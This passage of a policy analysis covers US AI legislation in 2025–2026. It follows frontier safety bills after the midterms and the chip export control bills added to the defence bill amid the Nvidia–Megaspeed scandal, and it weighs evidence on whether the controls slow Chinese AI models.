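Negotiations with the companies also continued outside Congress, and later that autumn leading AI developers signed a voluntary White House Accord on developing advanced systems responsibly. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, she and Obernolte welcomed it as an important step. Coalition members had already argued in their letter that voluntary promises go only as far as companies allow. An accord may also ease some of the pressure for a law, because politicians can cite it as evidence that they have acted.

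### After the midterm elections

Democrats won majorities in the House and Senate in November. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado then tried to make AI an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader between Chuck Schumer, who already led the Senate Democrats, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. In a letter of November 19, he asked for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). He wrote that the plan should support independent evaluation of AI systems and deal with the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also wanted Democrats to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves beyond human control.

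Hickenlooper proposed a special Senate committee on AI amid a wider debate among Senate Democrats about how to set up safeguards quickly in the new Congress (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers legally liable (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, 2026). Van Hollen, a candidate to lead the Senate, was campaigning on the kind of outside audits that Wiener had removed from SB 53 just over a year earlier to satisfy his opponents.

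However, both senators listed safety among many other issues. Hickenlooper started with young people's careers, energy bills and farmers' water. Van Hollen's plan also covered the cost of data centres, stronger export controls, the AI industry's finances and a competition bill. Safety groups had more attention from the Senate's future majority than ever before, but they shared it with almost everyone else who had concerns about AI. Leicht expects safety groups to lose influence in this situation.

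The choice of Senate leader might also affect how the next bargain is negotiated. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) blame Schumer for doing much of the Senate's AI work in private in 2023, when he last led the majority. They consider it a missed opportunity and want the next leader to work in public. Open hearings would make it harder for industry to remove a clause unnoticed, but also harder for a safety group to explore the sort of private compromise Leicht recommends without alarming its allies.

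On the day of Hickenlooper's letter, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal floor in place of the July bill's ceiling. In her press release, carried by Targeted News Service, she said the full text would follow. The wording will matter because the fight over the June draft was largely about the phrase "specifically regulating". Another federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, existed only in outline.

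Preparation continued in early December. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that two Democrats and a Republican were forming a House group on AI safety and innovation. Senator Elissa Slotkin wanted a joint congressional committee modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. Bernie Sanders wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans favoured safety guardrails, though with agreement that high, they probably had very different guardrails in mind.

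By then none of the year's frontier safety proposals had become law. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the new Congress convenes in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

### Did waiting bring better terms?

Leaders of the safety coalition had rejected the June draft partly because they expected a better offer later, and on state laws they got one. The draft threatened a wide and uncertain range of state laws for three years, while the July bill threatened a much narrower range permanently. Trahan's November revision would let states go further than Congress. The federal provisions improved less steadily, since the July bill added emergency powers but left out the draft's whistleblower protections and, apparently, the money for CAISI.

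The sponsors made the July improvement because critics had told them exactly what was wrong. Waiting explains little of it, since the change came only seven weeks after the draft and well before the election. Public Knowledge offered to help fix the preemption section and endorsed the result. The opposition of more than 130 organisations probably made the sponsors more willing to listen, so the groups that negotiated may have benefited from those that refused. That would fit Leicht's case for several independent organisations, even though he disagreed with the refusal.

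The November revision is closer to what the coalition was waiting for, but by then Democrats had won both chambers, AI had become an election issue, and there had been a summer of alarming incidents. If Republicans had kept control of Congress, the same coalition making the same demands might have been offered another ceiling. With so many changes at once, it is hard to tell whether the coalition's leaders judged the politics correctly or were lucky.

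A better offer is also worth less if it is harder to pass. If a group values the new terms twice as highly as the old ones, waiting was a good decision only if the delay cut the chance of enactment by no more than half. The chance of enacting either set of terms is unknown, but the new terms appear hard to pass. By Hickenlooper's count, Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so they would still need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. They would probably also need the signature of Trump, who has spent more than a year trying to limit state AI laws.

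Preemption was the main thing Republicans like Obernolte wanted from the deal. Trahan announced the November version as her own. If it gives up preemption, Republicans will need another reason to vote for it. Fear of a catastrophe might be enough, particularly after another serious incident. The July bill's limits on emergency orders might also attract AI developers that do not want to be treated as Anthropic was in June.

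How much was lost by waiting depends on how good the June draft was. Bullock thought enacting it unchanged would be worse than enacting nothing, so in his view the groups were right to reject it even if Congress never passes a better bill. Leicht put more weight on building up a federal regulator, so he counts each month without one as a loss. If his forecast of the next policy window is right, the coalition has until late 2027 to get its better terms into law.

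## Chip export controls in the defence bills of 2025 and 2026

Three bills on chip exports came closer to becoming law in 2026 than any of the frontier safety proposals. On December 8 the chip bills were in the House's final text of the NDAA, the annual defence bill. Lawmakers had left a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the previous year's bill.

Nvidia was the main opponent both times. It designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI and wants to sell more of them to China. Many supporters were the same too. Few other episodes in AI policy allow such a direct comparison between a failed attempt and a more successful one, although several things changed between them.

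### The GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to about two dozen "countries of concern", including China. To get an export licence, a chipmaker would have had to certify that it had made this offer and had no backlog of American orders, according to *“America First” for AI Chips*, a post by the law firm Baker Botts. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that American buyers would have had 15 days to decide.

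Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the bill and presented it mostly as help for American buyers. Warren said that small businesses and startups should not have to wait behind China's technology giants. Banks said on Steve Bannon's podcast that it was "simply an American first amendment", as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported. But a rule like this would have stopped most sales to China for as long as American companies wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply.

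The bill's supporters included Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips and did not want to compete with Chinese customers for them. Nvidia called the bill unnecessary because the company would never deprive its American customers of chips. The think tank CSIS objected in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* that the bill would restrict even older chips that posed no threat to national security. Brookings warned in *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* that it would damage the worldwide market for American chips.

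David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued more broadly that China was quickly learning to do without American chips, and that the United States could lose the AI race to the Chinese company Huawei if it did not sell its chips more widely. By late September he was urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

He failed in the Senate. Roger Wicker, the Republican in charge of the defence bill there, had put GAIN AI in his manager's amendment, a package of changes meant to be uncontroversial. The Senate passed the whole bill by 77 votes to 20 on October 9. Senators did not have to vote on GAIN AI separately, so the tally is weak evidence of how many of them supported it. The House had passed its own version a month earlier without GAIN AI or the Chip Security Act, another chip bill then before Congress, according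 to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025).

When the two chambers pass different versions, negotiators write a final text and can drop anything that only one chamber approved. During this stage, White House officials asked members of Congress to reject GAIN AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke to reporters outside House Speaker Mike Johnson's office in Washington on December 3, 2025. Lawmakers left the measure out that week, which Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called a massive win for the company.

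The FIGHT China Act, another measure in the same negotiations, suggests how much this lobbying mattered. It restricted American investment in Chinese technology, and it too was in the Senate's version but not the House's. A source who thought GAIN AI might be dead was still "pretty optimistic and confident" about the investment measure, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025). A measure could therefore be hostile to China and absent from the House bill and still have good prospects, but Nvidia and the White House were also working against GAIN AI.

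Part of GAIN AI appears to have survived its defeat. Around the same time, the Trump administration decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip better than anything Chinese companies made but weaker than Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The government would take 25% of the money. The Commerce Department published the rule for these sales in January 2026, and Banks later said that it incorporated the core principles of GAIN AI. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since his next bill was designed to write that rule into law and included conditions on American supply.

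### What the three bills require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three of the later bills between January and April 2026.

| Bill | Main requirements | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months; a licence for each export of other advanced chips to those countries, after the Commerce Department certifies that certain conditions are met | 42–2, January 21 |
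| Chip Security Act | Advanced chips must have technology that verifies their location before companies can export them; Commerce has 180 days to set the first requirements | 42–0, March 26 |
| MATCH Act | American and allied countries' controls on the machines and parts used to make chips must match more closely | 36–8, April 22 |

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chaired the committee, introduced AI OVERWATCH in December 2025, the same month GAIN AI failed. The table gives the terms of the Senate version, which Banks sponsored and described in a press release carried by WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Before the Commerce Department could license exports of less advanced AI chips, it would have to certify to Congress that these sales would not reduce American supply, use up factory capacity needed for American orders, break existing rules on who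 may use the chips, or help unauthorised people gain remote access to them. The department could not approve exports in bulk.

In committee, Democrats wanted the bill to be stricter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove supported it after an amendment added a two-year ban on sales to China and other adversaries, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026). Mast therefore gained votes through a concession on the bill's own subject, without having to add anything about jobs or children.

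Sacks also opposed this bill, and Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, did too. In the week before the vote, several pro-Trump influencers posted similar attacks on the bill that repeated the same errors. Mast accused them of taking money to copy Nvidia's arguments, but the Daily Caller News Foundation reported that no direct evidence linked them to a paid campaign. The posts had little effect in the committee, where only two members voted no and one voted present.

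Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led the older Chip Security Act, which dated from May 2025. By the time it cleared the committee, 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats supported it, according to the legislative news service Legis1. The bill addressed smuggling rather than legal sales. If a company outside China buys chips and secretly moves them there, a chip that reports its location could reveal the transfer.

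Two events had helped the bill. A House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party had reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used advanced Nvidia chips. A week before the March vote, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described the indictment as making the bill more urgent. It reported a voice vote, though other accounts give the result as 42–0.

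The MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware, deals with China's ability to make its own chips. Chipmaking machines come from only a few countries, and the Dutch company ASML is one of the main suppliers. If American rules are stricter than allied ones, a Chinese factory can buy from an ally what it can't buy from an American firm. Mast argued in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these machines China probably could not make its own advanced chips for years.

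The MATCH Act was the most disputed of the three. Eight members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted against it. The committee approved other changes to export law by 44 votes to 0 that day, including a ten-year time limit for prosecuting violations, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

### From the Senate text to the House's final text

In July 2026 Banks announced that AI OVERWATCH was in the Senate's defence bill. By late August, all three measures were reportedly in the Senate manager's amendment, including a stronger version of the MATCH Act than the one the House committee had approved. GAIN AI had reached a similar stage a year earlier.

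House leaders still had to agree. On August 27 three conservative organisations wrote to Speaker Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise, asking them to join their Senate colleagues in supporting the three bills. Scalise had led the failed attempt to put preemption in the previous year's bill. The Foundation for American Innovation published the letter as *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026). Samuel Hammond signed for the foundation, Chris Griswold for American Compass, a think tank that favours government support for American industry, and Steve Chartan for Heritage Action, the campaigning arm of the Heritage Foundation.

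The letter cited the three committee votes and quoted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan on the need to deny advanced computing power to adversaries. It mentioned recent reports that Chinese developers had trained Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, on restricted Blackwell chips, at least partly inside China. The signers concluded that Congress should strengthen the existing export ban and its enforcement, although opponents could have cited the same reports as evidence that bans do not work.

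The next obstacle was the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for export controls. Leaders who negotiate the defence bill usually want the responsible committee's approval before adding measures from outside defence policy. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the committee, first publicly supported the three bills on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

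Five days later, the three bills were in the House's final text. The table of contents of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also lists a law on water projects and another on forests. To vote against the MATCH Act, a member would have had to vote against both of these laws, as well as military construction and aircraft purchases.

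On December 9, Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. The bill still needed final votes in both chambers and Trump's signature.

### Megaspeed and the Nvidia hearing

In the autumn of 2026, a scandal over Nvidia turned chip smuggling from a specialist concern into a major political story. US prosecutors were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's products, had helped smuggle them to China. A federal indictment alleged that Megaspeed had helped divert restricted technology there, but the company denied wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accused of being a Chinese spy, so members of Congress wanted to know whether Nvidia's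 leadership had put the controls at risk.

On December 1, House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. He appeared publicly before Scott's committee on December 3, exactly a year after he visited the Capitol during the fight over GAIN AI. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told Scott he regretfully believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He said Nvidia had complied with the law and was improving its safeguards. Several Republicans attacked his judgement or credibility, and one wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board.

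The hearing was the sort of focusing event that Birkland studied, although it revealed a suspected crime rather than a disaster. It had a clear cause, a well-known person to blame, and a subject that both parties already disliked. Scott told anyone looking for bipartisanship that they had found it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

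But the hearing explains only part of what Congress did that week. The Business Times reports that Scott approved the bills before he opened the hearing, so Huang's public answers did not persuade him. The scandal as a whole probably had more influence. On November 24, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) already described many Republicans as ready to pass tighter controls. The hearing may have mattered more to other members, and to leaders who might otherwise have taken the bills out again.

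The three bills also differ in how relevant they are to the scandal. The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling directly. AI OVERWATCH mostly concerns sales that need the government's permission, whereas smugglers already break the law. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines, which had nothing to do with Megaspeed. It went into the defence bill with the others because it was ready and concerned China, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

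The package had no clear remedy for one of Scott's complaints, that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely, in places like Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A location check would not detect this, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be. AI OVERWATCH mentions remote access only as one of the conditions for licensing less advanced chips. A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, was not included in the House's defence bill in 2025.

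### Other differences between the two years

The chip campaigners asked for more on their second attempt, unlike Wiener with SB 53. GAIN AI would have let Nvidia sell chips to China once it had met American demand, while AI OVERWATCH would ban sales of the best chips to China even then. The 2026 package also covered smuggling and chipmaking machines.

In one respect, though, the new demand was easier to accept. The government already prohibited sales of the most advanced chips to China, so the ban in AI OVERWATCH would mainly stop the administration from allowing them later. GAIN AI could have blocked sales that were legal or soon would be. Nvidia would therefore lose less immediate business under AI OVERWATCH, but it could no longer lobby the president for an exception.

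This also let Republicans support the bill without appearing to oppose Trump. Banks said that he was reinforcing "President Trump's policy", and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) likewise described the bill as codifying parts of the Commerce Department's H200 rule. These descriptions slightly overstated the bill's alignment with Trump, whose own AI adviser opposed it. Banks had tried the same approach in 2025 with his "American first" slogan, but it had not won over the White House.

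The bills of 2026 had a better record in the House than GAIN AI, which entered the final negotiations as a Senate provision that the House had left out of its own bill. By the spring of 2026, the responsible House committee had held three recorded votes on the new bills, and even the most contested bill had won more than four-fifths of the votes. To remove the measures, leaders would have had to overrule most of their own party's members on that committee.

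Preparation was not enough on its own. The Chip Security Act had existed since May 2025, but the House left it out of that year's defence bill. In August 2026, four months after the last of the three committee votes, conservative groups were still asking House leaders to act. Scott did not endorse the bills until December.

The White House's position on the bills by the end of 2026 is harder to judge. Trump had supported Huang in public. Huang told senators that the president had called him twice during his brief absence as Nvidia's chief executive, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return. Support for Huang is not the same as opposition to the bills, and in late November Talking Points Memo still described pressure from Trump against the legislation as a possibility.

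Such pressure would probably have been less effective than in 2025, because Republicans now had a scandal to explain to voters. The article also suggested that the controls might win a veto-proof majority, or two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The previous year's defence bill had passed by 312 to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate, both comfortably above two-thirds (Holland & Knight, 2025). Once the chip measures were in the final text, a president could have stopped them only by vetoing the entire defence bill, with a good chance of being overridden.

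The House had passed its version of the 2026 bill in July by a narrow and largely party-line vote, but that vote did not reliably predict the final result. In 2025, the House had passed its first version by 231 to 196, and 81 more members voted for the final one.

The midterm elections may have helped too. Democrats were due to take over the Senate in January, and Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Banking Committee, was already referring to "Chairman Elizabeth Warren". He expected her and several Republicans to pursue Nvidia even if his party's interest faded under pressure from Trump. If the three bills had failed in December, Warren could have started again a month later with something stricter. Republican leaders and Nvidia's allies therefore had less to gain from delay than in 2025, when Republicans were going to control both chambers for another year.

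### A narrow demand with varied supporters

Over the two years, supporters of chip controls included conservative think tanks, security hawks in both parties, two of the world's largest technology companies, at least one AI safety group and a progressive senator who wants strict regulation of large companies. They did not need to agree about AI in general. At the hearing, Warren said that Americans had spoken in favour of aggressive action on AI and that she would fight for it in the new Congress. But she added that, whatever people thought about AI regulation, she had met nobody who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

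The alliance against the moratorium on state AI laws also had a broad membership and a narrow agenda, but the supporters of chip controls had to agree on legislative text. That was easier than agreeing on a frontier safety bill because a limit on exports could serve members with different but related aims. Microsoft wanted chips for its data centres, and Mast wanted to keep them from Chinese military companies.

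Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is the AI safety group with the clearest record in the first campaign. In early September 2025 it wrote to Senate leaders supporting GAIN AI, mainly arguing that Nvidia's sales to China could harm American competitors. After the Senate vote, ARI's president, Brad Carson, called it "a badge of honor to put the U.S. first". MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, also noted that Nvidia was developing a new chip for China that would be more powerful than the H20 it had been selling there. Transport Topics named AI safety advocates and China hawks as the main forces on the losing side.

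While ARI pushed for chip controls, it was also working in a broad coalition to block preemption in the same defence bill. The focused ask and the coalition work did not obviously conflict. Unions and child safety groups had no reason to object to chip controls, which, unlike Leicht's proposed deal, did not take away any state law they valued. A group can pursue both strategies if its focused ask takes away nothing its allies value, although it still has to divide its staff time.

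The conservative groups were useful for a different reason, which was that Republican leaders were more likely to listen to Heritage Action than to an organisation with Democratic donors. FDD Action, the campaigning arm of a hawkish foreign policy think tank, also used its January *Action Alert* (2026) to ask committee members to support AI OVERWATCH, and it sent another alert for the Chip Security Act in March. These groups were committed to confronting China before the bills existed, so they were hard to dismiss as a front for AI safety donors.

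A letter or an alert uses little political capital. Among politicians, Republicans such as Banks and Mast probably took the largest risks by pushing for controls against the wishes of a president from their own party. Mast also quarrelled publicly with influencers popular among his party's voters. Democrats had much less to lose. Microsoft and Amazon risked annoying an important supplier by supporting GAIN AI, but they stood to gain better access to its products.

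### Credit, luck and hostility to China

Hostility to China is the largest reason chip controls had so much support in Congress to begin with. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (August 2026) described efforts to counter Beijing throughout both chambers' proposals, from Taiwan to supply chains. Some members would have tried to restrict chip sales even without AI safety groups. But hostility to China was also strong in 2025, when GAIN AI failed, so it can't fully explain the different result.

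The most obvious change was the Megaspeed scandal, which no advocate could have arranged. Without it, the three bills might easily have failed like GAIN AI, which also had bipartisan sponsors and a place in the Senate text. The stronger committee votes would have improved their chances, but perhaps not enough to overcome renewed opposition from Nvidia and the White House. The Business Times attributed lawmakers' support for the package to the fresh criticism of Huang and Nvidia's leadership, but noted that the bills had been in development for months.

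Those months of work influenced how Congress acted on its anger. Without finished bills, senators could have held the same hearing and demanded documents, then left for the holidays without advancing any legislation. Drafting a rule on chip location or allied export controls in a few weeks would have been difficult, and Cruz's rushed exemptions to the moratorium show how hurried drafting can go wrong. Advocates and sponsors therefore deserve a good deal of credit for what was in the package, but less for getting it moving in December.

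Most of that credit belongs to members of Congress, their staff and the China hawks, and the evidence for AI safety groups' influence is thinner. As with the historical examples of ready-made bills, people inside government wrote the texts that mattered. ARI sent its letter before the Senate passed GAIN AI, but Wicker might have included the measure without the letter. ARI's support in 2025 may also have helped keep the subject under discussion the following year, but nobody has measured either effect.

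For a small group, the important number is how much its own work raises the chance of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that China hawks alone would give a chip bill a 0.60 chance of passing and that a safety group's help would raise it to 0.63. The return on the group's effort would be only three percentage points. The group might achieve more by supporting a bill with a 0.10 chance if its help would double that chance. But a letter in support of the chip bill takes far fewer resources than a campaign, so even three points could be worth the effort if the controls reduce the risks the group cares about.

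The same approach would also be hard to copy for frontier safety rules. Supporters had not agreed on which text to pass, even after the alarming incidents of 2026. Their bills would place new duties on American AI developers, while the chip bills mainly restrict what companies can sell abroad, which could benefit some of the largest American AI companies.

If the defence bill passed, the Commerce Department would still have to set the requirements for verifying a chip's location and certify that exports met the conditions in AI OVERWATCH. Scott's committee had authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17. Officials who disliked the controls could write weak requirements or approve licences too readily, and advocates would then need to press for enforcement after the news had stopped covering the scandal.

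## What chip export controls achieve

Chip export controls can reduce AI risk only indirectly. To do so, they have to leave Chinese developers with fewer chips and less computing power, the shortage has to delay or weaken Chinese models, and that setback has to make a catastrophe less likely. Researchers have measured the early steps fairly well, but there is little evidence for the last one, which AI safety groups care about most.

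### How China gets its computing power

Analysts often count computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak arithmetic speed with that of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the known sources and estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article starts instead from how much computing power Chinese AI models need and reaches nearly the same figure.

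| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main measure directed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | AI OVERWATCH Act (future sales) |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Chip Security Act |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | MATCH Act |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Commerce Department rule of November 2026 |

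Just over half of the total is smuggled or accessed remotely, which the export rules either failed to prevent or did not cover. Even so, about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and only about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks the industry.

Export controls explain only part of the difference. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they could hardly have matched American spending. In testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan blamed both the controls and a lack of capital.

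How much a control stops also depends on its exact limits. After the first broad chip controls in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips but nearly the same arithmetic speed. Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them in the year before Washington restricted those as well. The Commerce Department's H200 rule could matter more, since the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that it could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so a million would raise ChinaTalk's total by more than a third. But Asia Times reported that Nvidia had not delivered any by the Beijing summit of May 2026, because China's government was urging companies to put domestic chips first.

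Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, more than ChinaTalk estimates, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch's estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and news reports about missing chips and allows for undiscovered cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by what each probably sells, which gives about 700,000. The range is wide because investigators may be finding anywhere from a tenth of the smuggling to most of it.

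Smuggling also seems to be growing. The security think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. Epoch AI, which partly borrowed CNAS's method, estimated 169,000 for that year and 280,000 for 2025. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the computing power in the known allegations, so location checks might expose a large share of the trade. Smuggled chips may cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. 660,000 H100-equivalents is only about 3% of the world's total, so smuggling matters a great deal to China but leaves it far below American levels.

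Remote access is the largest source in the table and the least certain. Until recently, renting chips abroad was generally legal. ChinaTalk doubts that developers can use distant chips for large training runs, because of network delays. One reader replied that Chinese limits on sending data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access that took effect immediately. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing. The rule could do more than any of the three chip bills if officials enforce it, but a later administration could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

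### Whether Chinese chips can fill the gap

Opponents often argue that controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. In June 2026 the Chinese delivery company Meituan launched LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters trained entirely on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told Fortune (2026) that this would have been "inconceivable" in October 2022.

One such model does not mean that Chinese factories can supply a whole industry. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output. Nvidia makes more chips, and each is much faster, so Huawei's output still provides less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

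Huawei's worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei has relied heavily on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. As Chinese memory production grows, processors become the main limit. Controls on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, keep Chinese factories from packing transistors as densely as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The MATCH Act may therefore matter most of the three chip bills in the long run.

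The argument about Chinese chipmaking also holds only if China would stay dependent on American chips when it could buy them. China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 in 2025 and has since been reluctant to import the more powerful H200, which suggests it would not. Critics can answer that the controls made Beijing wary of relying on American suppliers. That is probably part of the explanation, but approving H200 sales did not remove the wariness.

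Still, the advantage may be temporary. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits in its AI chips by 2030, which could make up for some of the missing machines. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* draws a similar lesson from Western technology controls during the Cold War, which delayed adversaries but did not stop them from acquiring the technology.

### From fewer chips to weaker models

CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best American models. That is close to the seven-month average since 2023 in Epoch AI's index, where the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

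Some other measures make the gap look trivial. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7% (reported in Caixin Global, 2026), and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Percentages like these can mislead when models are close to full marks. In tests by CAISI (2026), DeepSeek scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek's model looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself had chosen.

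In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the American advantage as gone. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by British and American government testers, found K3 well behind at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag might reach nine months.

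Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a good example of how export controls can let some chips through and still constrain a Chinese developer. The restricted Blackwell chips that Moonshot reportedly used were in the data centres of two Chinese firms. Neither firm had enough, so Moonshot's engineers had to link small groups of chips across separate data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. After the launch, Moonshot ran out of capacity and put new subscribers on a waiting list. The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg report, says instead that Alibaba supplied 20,000 older Nvidia chips for the training. The White House says Moonshot also used Blackwell chips in Thailand.

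DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips also delayed the training of one model, according to SemiAnalysis. In February 2026 an American official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The chip shortage has led to delays, extra engineering and waiting lists, but it has not made Chinese models expensive for users. K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

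Chinese developers make up for some of the missing computing power through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. In one project, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for further training of an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. If so, chip controls do not block the most important way Chinese developers are catching up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed with the official and credited better engineering, algorithms and data. Brookings also says distillation is probably only part of the explanation.

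Distillation and better algorithms help explain why Chinese models are only seven or eight months behind despite a chip disadvantage of three or four years. It is unclear how much of that lag the controls caused, because they began just before ChatGPT's release and there is no earlier period of intense competition to compare with. Comparisons of public models may also understate the gap. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu, warned in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap might be widening, because American companies have many unreleased models.

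### Whether the delay reduces risk

Supporters say a lead over China gives American developers time for safety work. A compulsory three-month test before release would use up less than half of an eight-month lead, but all of a three-month one. However, chip controls do not require developers to spend that time on safety. American companies also race each other, and a lead over China does not slow them. The controls could speed them up. CNAS (2026) finds that chip production now limits how fast the industry can build computing capacity, and many of the chips that Chinese companies cannot buy would go to American developers.

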